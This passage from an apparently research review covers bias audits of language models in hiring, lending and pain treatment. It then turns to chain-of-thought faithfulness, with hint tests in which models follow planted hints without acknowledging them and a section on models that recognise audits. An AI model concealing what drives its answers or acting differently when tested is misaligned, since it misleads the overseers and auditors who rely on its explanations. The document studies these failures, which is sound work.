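Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, exclusion rules and corrections before running any model. An auditor who does not know in advance what to look for can instead split the data, search one half freely and test the findings on the other. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this for patterns in a model's errors. In simulations with no real patterns, a Benjamini–Hochberg search at a false discovery rate of 10% found at least one false pattern in about 5% to 7% of audits. Requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second half reduced this to about 1.5%.

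### Why significant effects are too large

Suppose the sentence about religion raises approvals by 1 point, and the auditor has 1,000 files with a discordant share of 6%. The standard error is 0.77 points, so an estimate has to exceed 1.5 points to be significant. Only estimates that overstate the effect by chance can do so. About a quarter of such audits would find a significant effect, and their estimates would average 2 points, twice the true effect.

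A stricter threshold makes this worse. After a Bonferroni correction for 50 cues, an estimate must exceed 2.5 points to count as significant. Only about 2% of audits would then detect the effect, and they would overstate it nearly threefold. The correction reduces false positives, but the estimates that pass it are less reliable.

Larger samples fix both problems. With 4,700 files, the power is 80% and the average significant estimate is 1.1 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a similar example for comparisons of language models. It advises distrusting any significant difference from a test with only 500 items, where the power was about 25%. With 2,000 items, the power was nearly 80%, and significant results exaggerated the true difference by a factor of only 1.1.

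Picking the largest of many results exaggerates the size of the effect. In one test, Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5. The three largest differences fell from 67, 55 and 44 points in the first half of the data to 48, 42 and 34 in the second, while the three smaller ones grew. Auditors who find an effect by searching should therefore use fresh data to estimate the size they report.

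### What makes a null result informative

A non-significant result may mean that the cue has no important effect or that the audit was too small to detect one. The minimum detectable effect gives a first indication of which. If the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap, a non-significant result is useful evidence against gaps much larger than that. If it could reliably detect only a 20-point gap, it could easily have missed a smaller gap that still matters.

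An equivalence test checks whether the true gap lies within a margin that the auditor fixes before seeing the data, say 2 points. Unlike in a standard test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, so the auditor needs evidence to conclude that it is smaller. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +2 points or more and the other against a gap of −2 points or less. Both reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

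Imagine two audits in which the discordant pairs split evenly:

| Files | Discordant pairs | Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 and 6 | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | not shown |
| 1,000 | 30 and 30 | 0 | −1.3 to +1.3 | yes |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 for both audits, but only the second supports a claim that the average gap is smaller than 2 points. Neither supports a claim that it is smaller than 1 point. The auditor needs about 1,285 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points when the true gap is zero. This is slightly more than the number needed to detect a 2-point gap.

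An effect can also be statistically significant and within the margin. With 100,000 files, a gap of 0.3 points would be clearly different from zero and smaller than a 1-point margin. The choice of margin matters most, and it cannot be derived statistically. The margin should be the smallest gap that would change what anyone does or, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the size of an effect that earlier work reported. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the confidence interval could make almost any result pass.

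Equivalence tests still assume that the rest of the audit works. If a programming error mixed up the labels on half the files, a real gap would average out, and the confidence interval would be narrow and centred on zero. To catch this, the auditor can plant an effect of known size and check that the audit finds it, for example by changing 3% of the decisions from refusal to approval in the version with the cue before the analysis begins. This tests only the analysis, whereas instructing a copy of the model to favour one group also tests the prompts and the reading of answers, although the size of the resulting bias is harder to control.

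Planted effects need to be about as small as the effects in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their rankings of emergency patients:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted effect sizes, which suggests that the method works. But the audit could not distinguish the two smaller effects from zero, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the disputed effects were about that size.

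Planting the same effect in many simulated datasets directly measures an audit's power, including any loss from corrections and second checks. Repantis and colleagues found no patterns in a model's errors on two public tests. They then simulated audits of the same size, each with one real pattern. When that pattern raised the error rate by 15 points, their method confirmed it in fewer than 10% of simulations. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points for one test and 46 for the other, so their null results don't rule out quite large effects.

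## What audits of language models in hiring, lending and medicine found

Audits that gave language models the role of a recruiter, loan officer or doctor have produced conflicting results. Some found a penalty for Black applicants, some found a preference for them, and others detected no difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the models tested, the prompts used and the kinds of answer requested.

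### Hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' study of large employers to language models. For each of about 6,000 entry-level US job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White. Gao and colleagues sent all 24,024 pairs to 14 models at temperature 0 and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. These are the results for seven of the models:

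| Model | Share of yes answers | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Flip rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.1 for White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | 0.6 for Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.0 for Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.2 for Black names |
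| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.1 for Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.7 for Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 1.6 for Black names |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the oldest of the 14 models and the only one that favoured White names. Its gap was about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Seven later models favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests. The other six showed smaller gaps that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

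GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in more than a tenth of the pairs, but almost equally often in each direction, so there is no sign of a racial gap. Gemma 4 31B changed few answers, but about two-thirds of the changes favoured the Black name, so its small gap is well established. Gao and colleagues did not rerun any prompts unchanged, and they used commercial providers, where temperature 0 does not remove all randomness. It is therefore unclear how many of GPT-oss-120b's changes were caused by particular names.

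This audit's confidence intervals come from resampling the job postings, not the names. If callback rates varied by 2 points from one name to another, this would add a standard error of about 0.4 points even with 40 names per group. The gaps for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B are too large for this error to explain, but gaps of 0.6 or 0.7 points are not.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps when prompts were more realistic. Karvonen and Marks used 111 information technology résumés and always told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B invited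 Black candidates 11 points more often than White ones. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the preference. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. They also tried other companies and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap they found favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

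Both audits asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for yes-or-no answers. It favoured Black names by 0.4 points in one and by at least 6 in the other. Gao and colleagues' prompts also named the employer, so a company name alone cannot explain the difference between the audits. Karvonen and Marks included the instruction not to discriminate both with and without the company details, so the details did affect their results. The details may have an effect only in combination with that instruction, which Gao and colleagues did not use. Most of the "realistic" prompts also lacked a detailed job description, which a real recruiter would have.

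### Lending and consumer finance

The clearest evidence of a penalty for Black applicants comes from mortgages. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Further experiments signalled race through the applicant's name or city, or told the model to "use no bias". Compared with identical White applicants, or with applicants from the city in the same state with the smallest Black share, the results were:

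| How the prompt signalled race | Approvals | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Stated race, with "use no bias" | no difference detected | 0.14 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | no significant difference | 0.06 points higher |

Lenders are not allowed to use race in their decisions, so a real system would probably not receive it as a labelled field. The results for names are therefore closer to practice, and those effects were much smaller. The penalty with stated race was largest for applicants with weak finances. At a credit score about 60 points below average, the model approved Black applicants 13.3 percentage points less often. This fits the expectation that a cue mostly changes decisions near the approval threshold.

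Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with stated race on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Racial differences in approvals were less consistent, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved 99% to 100% of all loans, which left almost no room for a gap.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer. It gave a usable answer to nearly all prompts about White applicants but to only 74% of those about Black applicants. Among the usable answers, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than White applicants. An auditor who counted only usable answers would have missed the difference in refusals, and a refusal could itself delay or discourage an applicant.

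A newer mortgage audit, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), found no racial gap. It gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications under 15 Black-sounding and 15 White-sounding names. If the model approved just one of the two applications in 6% of pairs, a sample of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.8 percentage points or more, so approvals alone could not rule out a gap like the 1.3 points in Bowen and colleagues' test with names. But the audit also compared how strongly the model favoured "approve" over "deny" in each version, and this more sensitive measure showed no racial difference either.

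*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested writing style instead of names. Two models rewrote each of 1,000 US consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, which suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. Three systems then decided whether the complainant should receive money. Complaints in styles that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer succeeded slightly more often, but no gap exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint receiving different decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

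Some of this instability could come from rewrites that altered the facts. When Priest had two other models check a sample, one flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. But the instability persisted among rewrites that neither model flagged. The exact wording could therefore decide the outcome for any one complainant, even though no group lost much on average.

An audit of final decisions can also miss differences earlier in the process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) found that identity cues in simulated credit underwriting could change how the system allocated investigations among applicants, even where approvals did not consistently favour any group. An approved applicant may still have faced more questions than an otherwise identical applicant with a different name.

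### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to offer opioids. They ran some models at more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinical expert had written for an earlier study. They made 1,386 comparisons between White men and seven other groups of patients. No difference remained statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study.

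That total makes the null result look stronger than it is. The six cases account for 672 of the comparisons. With only six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so practically none of those comparisons could have stayed significant after the correction, whatever the models did. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 714 comparisons on the 50 expert-written cases.

On those 50 cases, Young and Matthews ruled out all but small differences in pain ratings. Of 238 comparisons, 237 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids are much less precise. Only 170 of the 238 comparisons of how often the model offered an opioid were equivalent within 5 percentage points, and including them all would require a margin of about 16 points. In many configurations the model offered an opioid to nearly everyone, which again left little room for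 a gap.

The choice of model affected dose recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. When the prompt stated race and sex, the share of responses recommending the high dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A hospital that switched models could change its patients' treatment much more than any racial difference in this audit would.

### Model generation

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first reversed the preference for White names and then, as the methods matured, brought the models closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured White names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026.

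The evidence for a general trend is weak, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues also report that models with larger racial gaps tend to have larger gender gaps, and take this as a sign of a common cause in training. But that correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the other 12 models with both results, it is about −0.07, effectively zero.

Other audits of older models do not show the same pattern. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models, Mistral and Gemini, and almost all its hiring results favoured women. Bowen and colleagues found a penalty for Black borrowers in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in hiring for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model of the same generation. The two audits differ in the task and in how they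 signalled race, so release date cannot be the whole explanation. Training may plausibly have changed the direction of some gaps, but showing this would require testing many models from each year with the same prompts.

### Rating, ranking and the order of candidates

The form of the question could also matter. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but ranked some of them lower when comparing appeals side by side. If this reversal were general, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one asked for ratings and the other for rankings.

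Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the reversal in hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the reversal did not appear.

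How much each null result rules out depends on the format:

- **Ratings in hiring.** Black names scored 0.05 points higher than White names, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.092. The equivalence test bounded the difference at 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090, which was the size of the effect in the earlier study.
- **Rankings in hiring.** After Vohra and Ravikiran added more data, they could bound any penalty for Black names at 0.052 positions, against a margin of 0.067.
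- **Rankings in lending and triage.** The smallest effects the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.
- **Yes-or-no decisions in hiring.** The gap was 0.2 points against Black names, with an interval from 0.5 against to 0.2 in favour.

The two equivalence results show only that any effect in hiring is smaller than the one Lukk reported. The last result is less informative than its narrow interval suggests. The five models made about 600 decisions on Black names, so 0.2 points is about one decision. The models evidently gave nearly the same answers whatever the name, but there were only 12 basic job applications, and perhaps none was borderline enough for a name to change the decision.

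Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions on average. This is larger than any demographic difference Vohra and Ravikiran estimated in the rankings, although the data are too noisy to be sure that order matters more. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting every group in each position equally often. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the model chose. They found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

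An audit's result can also depend on which decision the auditor asks about. Gerszberg and colleagues asked language models separately whether to hire a candidate and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women.

### How one audit mixed names with applications

In Vohra and Ravikiran's reworded test, the schedule that matched names to applications produced a false 0.32-point gap against Black names.

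A smaller example shows how the error arises. Suppose an auditor pairs four applications with six names by going through both lists in order, restarting each list when it ends. The first application gets names 1, 5 and 3, and then name 1 again. It never gets an even-numbered name, because four and six are both divisible by two. If the odd-numbered names are White and the even-numbered ones Black, two of the applications always have White names and the other two always have Black names. Any difference in quality between these two groups of applications will then look like an effect of race.

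In the reworded part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the applications with Black names had an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, while those with White names had 3.39. When they gave every application the same number of names from each group, the change of wording made almost no difference to the racial gap. An auditor can catch this error before the analysis by taking each application's average rating from the main audit and checking that the mean of these ratings is the same for every group of names.

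### Reasoning and sensitivity

Asking models to reason before they answer has had no consistent effect on the gaps. Karvonen and Marks found that the 6- to 9-point gaps with Meta's details disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, but a gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning turned on, and the ratings advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though the intervals overlap. In Young and Matthews's audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered opioids to Black men 10 points more often than to White men when the prompt stated their race.

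This may be partly because reasoning changes how strict a model is. Asking for reasons made the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. When a model is stricter, its borderline candidates are stronger, so a name may start to matter for some résumés and stop mattering for others. Auditors should therefore report the overall approval rate at each setting as well as the gap.

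A model can also show no gap because it barely uses the file. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared relatively unbiased could not tell relevant work experience from irrelevant. Young and Matthews had a related problem in their pilot, which included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models always repeated that number and the other two usually did, so their ratings could hardly differ by race. Young and Matthews removed the number before the main audit.

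Auditors can check whether a system is ignoring its input by changing a fact that ought to affect its output. Priest added a documented bank error with a financial loss to some complaints and rewrote others so that the problem was the writer's own mistake. The three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to these facts as to writing style, so their small style gaps are not a sign that they ignored the complaints.

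### Models that recognise an audit

If a model recognises a test of bias, it may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Four identical applications under four names make the purpose obvious. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier prompts in a new session and asked what the prompt was for. The share of answers that identified a test of fairness or bias depended heavily on how they asked:

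| Material in the earlier prompt | Multiple choice | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial contrast, yet the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from the list about three-quarters of the time, so the multiple-choice question evidently prompted that answer. The open question could instead undercount recognition, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

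When the prompt contained a single application, the models never identified it as a test of bias without being asked. Most of the hiring, lending and medical audits used prompts of that kind, so recognition of the test is not an obvious explanation for their null results. It also doesn't fit the mortgage results well. An applicant's stated race makes the purpose of a test easier to guess than a name does, but in Bowen and colleagues' audit, the penalty for Black applicants was more than six times as large when the prompt stated race as when it signaled race through a name. Recognition could help explain why Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after they added realistic details, but they did not measure it.

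### What courts and regulators ask for

Employers and software companies increasingly face legal questions about these systems. In June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

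New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. US regulators have long used a four-fifths threshold to screen for adverse impact, although Priest points out that under the rule itself, smaller differences may also count. The European Union's broader AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring.

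A comparison of selection rates measures differences in outcomes between groups, whereas a paired test measures whether changing the name on an application changes the decision. Suppose a model selects 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.70, below four-fifths. An auditor then swaps the names on all 2,000 applications, and no decision changes. The gap therefore comes from something other than the names, such as a requirement for unbroken employment that fewer of the Black applicants meet. US employment law can treat such a requirement as discriminatory if the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job, even when nobody considered race.

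A statistically significant gap can also pass the four-fifths rule. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo selected about 92% of candidates with White names and 90% of those with Black names. The difference was highly significant, but the impact ratio was 0.98, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku selected only a quarter of the candidates, so its 5.8-point gap in favor of women gives an impact ratio for men of about 0.79, just below the threshold. The same gap in percentage points lowers the ratio much more when a model selects few people.

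Comparing selection rates is also a less precise way to detect the influence of a name than changing the name on the same application, because differences between real applicants add noise. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study in which impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers then changed only the names and pronouns in the application materials and found slightly higher ratings for women and racial minorities across 11 models.

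A regulator needs to see those differences to judge how a tool affects the people who apply. A paired audit with fictitious candidates cannot show them, so the employer or the software company has to provide its records. A test of the name's influence has to run on the tool as the employer has configured it. None of the hiring audits described here tested Workday's software. Since a few paragraphs about a company's culture can turn a gap of less than 2 points into one of 11, a result for a general-purpose model would be weak evidence for either side in such a case.

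## Whether the model acknowledges the cue

To judge whether an influence is hidden, an auditor has to read what the model wrote in the pairs whose decisions changed. The results depend heavily on who or what reads it.

### What counts as an acknowledgment

A text acknowledges a cue if it presents the cue as a reason for the decision. A simple check is whether someone who read only that text would conclude that the cue had counted. Suppose a sentence about religion changed a lender's decision. These invented explanations are the hard cases:

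| What the model writes | Does it acknowledge religion? |
|---|---|
| "The applicant, a Methodist, earns $52,000. The income covers the loan." | No. It repeats the cue but gives income as the reason. |
| "The applicant's religion is irrelevant. The income covers the loan." | No. It denies that the cue counted. |
| "The applicant's ties to the community lower the risk." | No. It cites a possible proxy for religion, and a reader couldn't tell. |
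| Reasoning: "Regular churchgoers tend to repay." Answer: "The income covers the loan." | Yes in the reasoning, no in the answer. |

A search for the word "religion" or "Methodist" would get the first two wrong. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. The sentence "The context does not state that a Hindu is the one selling drugs" mentions a religious group, but only to reject an inference about it.

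Proxies are the hardest to score, because a phrase like "ties to the community" might be meant literally. The auditor can check by counting how often the phrase appears in the model's responses to each version of the files. If it appears mainly when the file names a religion, it is probably a substitute for naming the religion. That is useful to report, but as a separate finding, because a reader of the response still can't see the cue.

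The last row needs two scores. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the raw reasoning can lose or distort information, so an acknowledgment rate means little unless the auditor says which text it was measured on.

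Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for acknowledgment in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave models evidence of a user's political or ethical leanings and then asked for advice, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees. They counted the cue as acknowledged only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not if it merely noted that the user seemed conservative.

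Even a clear acknowledgment shows only what the model wrote, not how the cue affected its answer. In a test by Li and colleagues, the model treated an expert's opinion as a consideration in 73% of a selected set of reasoning texts, but seven experiments on its activations did not find how that opinion changed the answer. The model may have described the opinion's influence accurately, or it may have given a plausible but wrong account of it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) adds that pushing a model to mention a cue more often may only draw its attention to the cue, without making its stated reasoning more accurate.

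### The hint test

Most of the evidence on acknowledgment comes from exam questions with planted hints, an approach that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023 when they showed that models followed suggested answers without mentioning them. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint towards a different option, usually a wrong one.
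3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgment rate is the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the cue. But a model sometimes switches by chance. If it is about equally likely to answer B or C, it may pick B without the cue and C with it. If the cue happened to favour C, the test counts this as influence, even though the model has no influence to acknowledge.

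To correct for this, an auditor can ask the questions again without the hint and count how often the model moves to the same option anyway. Suppose that in 1,000 questions the model switches to the hinted option 200 times, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 120 of those cases, or 60%. On a second run without the hint, 40 answers move to that option. The hint therefore accounts for about 160 of the 200 switches. The corrected rate is 120 out of 160, or 75%, if the model acknowledged the hint in none of the chance switches, and 80 out of 160, or 50%, if it acknowledged the hint in all of them. The true rate is between these, and probably nearer 75%, because a model that reached the answer independently has less reason to credit the hint.

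*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to eleven models. It takes the rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it and subtracts the rate at which they chose the same option with no hint (8% minus 4% in the example). After the subtraction, simple hints still had some unacknowledged influence on every model, though its size varied about tenfold between models. With complex hints, which a model has to work out before it can use them, little influence remained. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points.

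Difficult questions make the problem worse. On 112 of the 398 questions in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a model chose the option that an expert had supposedly endorsed. Without the hint, it had answered only 48 of those 112 correctly, and it might have been guessing on the other 64.

Audits of decisions need the same correction. The discordant pairs among the 1,000 loan files split 45 to 15. If the 15 were random, about 15 of the 45 were too. A model that cited religion every time religion mattered would therefore cite it in about 30 of the 60 pairs. An auditor who expected it to do so in all 60 would wrongly conclude that it had concealed religion's influence in the other 30 or so.

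### *Lie to Me* and its two scoring methods

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. The 498 questions came from two standard exams, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random and pointed to it with six different hints. Five were written, and the sixth moved the chosen answer to the top of the list. This took 5,976 runs without a hint and 35,856 with one. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the runs with written hints.

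Young scored those 10,276 responses in two ways. The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, three language models voted on whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method put that question about dependence to Claude Sonnet 4 in every case. These were the acknowledgment rates:

| Hint | Switches | Phrases, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
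|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

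The overall rates differ by 12.9 points, but the two methods disagreed about 27% of the responses. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same responses, reports that the first method alone found an acknowledgment in 2,046 cases and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found one in 722. Much of this disagreement cancels out in the overall rates, as with flip rates and signed gaps.

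The disagreements between the two methods hardly cancel out for the professor hint. In 883 cases, only the phrase search found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. A typical text says that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, the model also arrived at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text gives the analysis as the reason for the answer.

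By the definition above, Claude Sonnet 4 classifies this example correctly. Its judgement is less convincing for the answer key in the tags, where it accepted the statement that option D "appears most consistent with the expected format" as an acknowledgement. A reader would be unlikely to recognise that as a reference to an answer key. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so neither method can be checked against an independent standard.

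The choice of method also affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the first method, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The companion paper puts the correlation between the two rankings at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable. Under Claude Sonnet 4, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted them.

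Comparisons between studies are even harder. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. Young attributes the difference between the studies partly to more explicitly worded hints, and possibly to updates to the model.

*Lie to Me* does not subtract chance switches. Its sixth hint gives a rough idea of how many there were, because it only moved an option to the top, without adding text, and the models switched to the chosen answer in just 186 of 5,976 runs. If each written hint also came with about 186 chance switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in none of them, removing them would raise Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 35.5% to about 50% for the earlier-conversation hint, but only from 53.9% to 59% for the professor hint, which produced three times as many switches. This estimate is crude,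 because moving an option to the top can make a model more or less likely to choose it, but it suggests that part of the low rate for the weakest hint comes from switches that the hint did not cause.

As in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, keywords for the hint were much more common in the reasoning (about 87.5% of texts, on average across models) than in the answers (28.6%). The gap varied widely between models, with figures of 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash but 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. Keyword counts can't establish Young's claim that models "systematically suppress" acknowledgment in their answers, because an answer to an exam question may just state the result briefly.

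### Comparing what moves the answer with what the explanation cites

The hint test covers one planted cue at a time, but in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that covers everything in the question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

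To generalise this, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with each concept changed or removed. Each concept then gets two numbers:

- **Its effect on the answer.** This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the change, averaged over the alternative values. It is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they diverge.
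- **Its effect according to the explanations.** This is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed versions.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that move the answer. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. One is checking the oven and the other is asking for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. The results for two models were:

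| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| How rich each man was | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which barely mattered, and never their wealth, which mattered a great deal. Its score was −0.34. The three pairs of numbers alone have a correlation of −0.50, but three points are too few for a reliable estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that also uses data from the other questions. Even so, the 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

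GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although it almost never mentioned wealth either. Its explanations cited the concept with the largest effect, which was enough for a high correlation. An auditor looking for hidden influence should therefore check the two numbers for the cue itself, because a model can get a good overall score and still leave an influential cue out of its explanations.

The method also revealed an influence that the researchers had not planted. Asked the original bake sale question, both models nearly always answered that it was impossible to say because the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often named the man asking for help, although the question was at least as ambiguous. The wealth details had apparently made the models cautious, perhaps because of safety training, but their explanations left this out. When answering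 a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited the patient's mental state on arrival, which affected its answer more than any other concept. It always cited the vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

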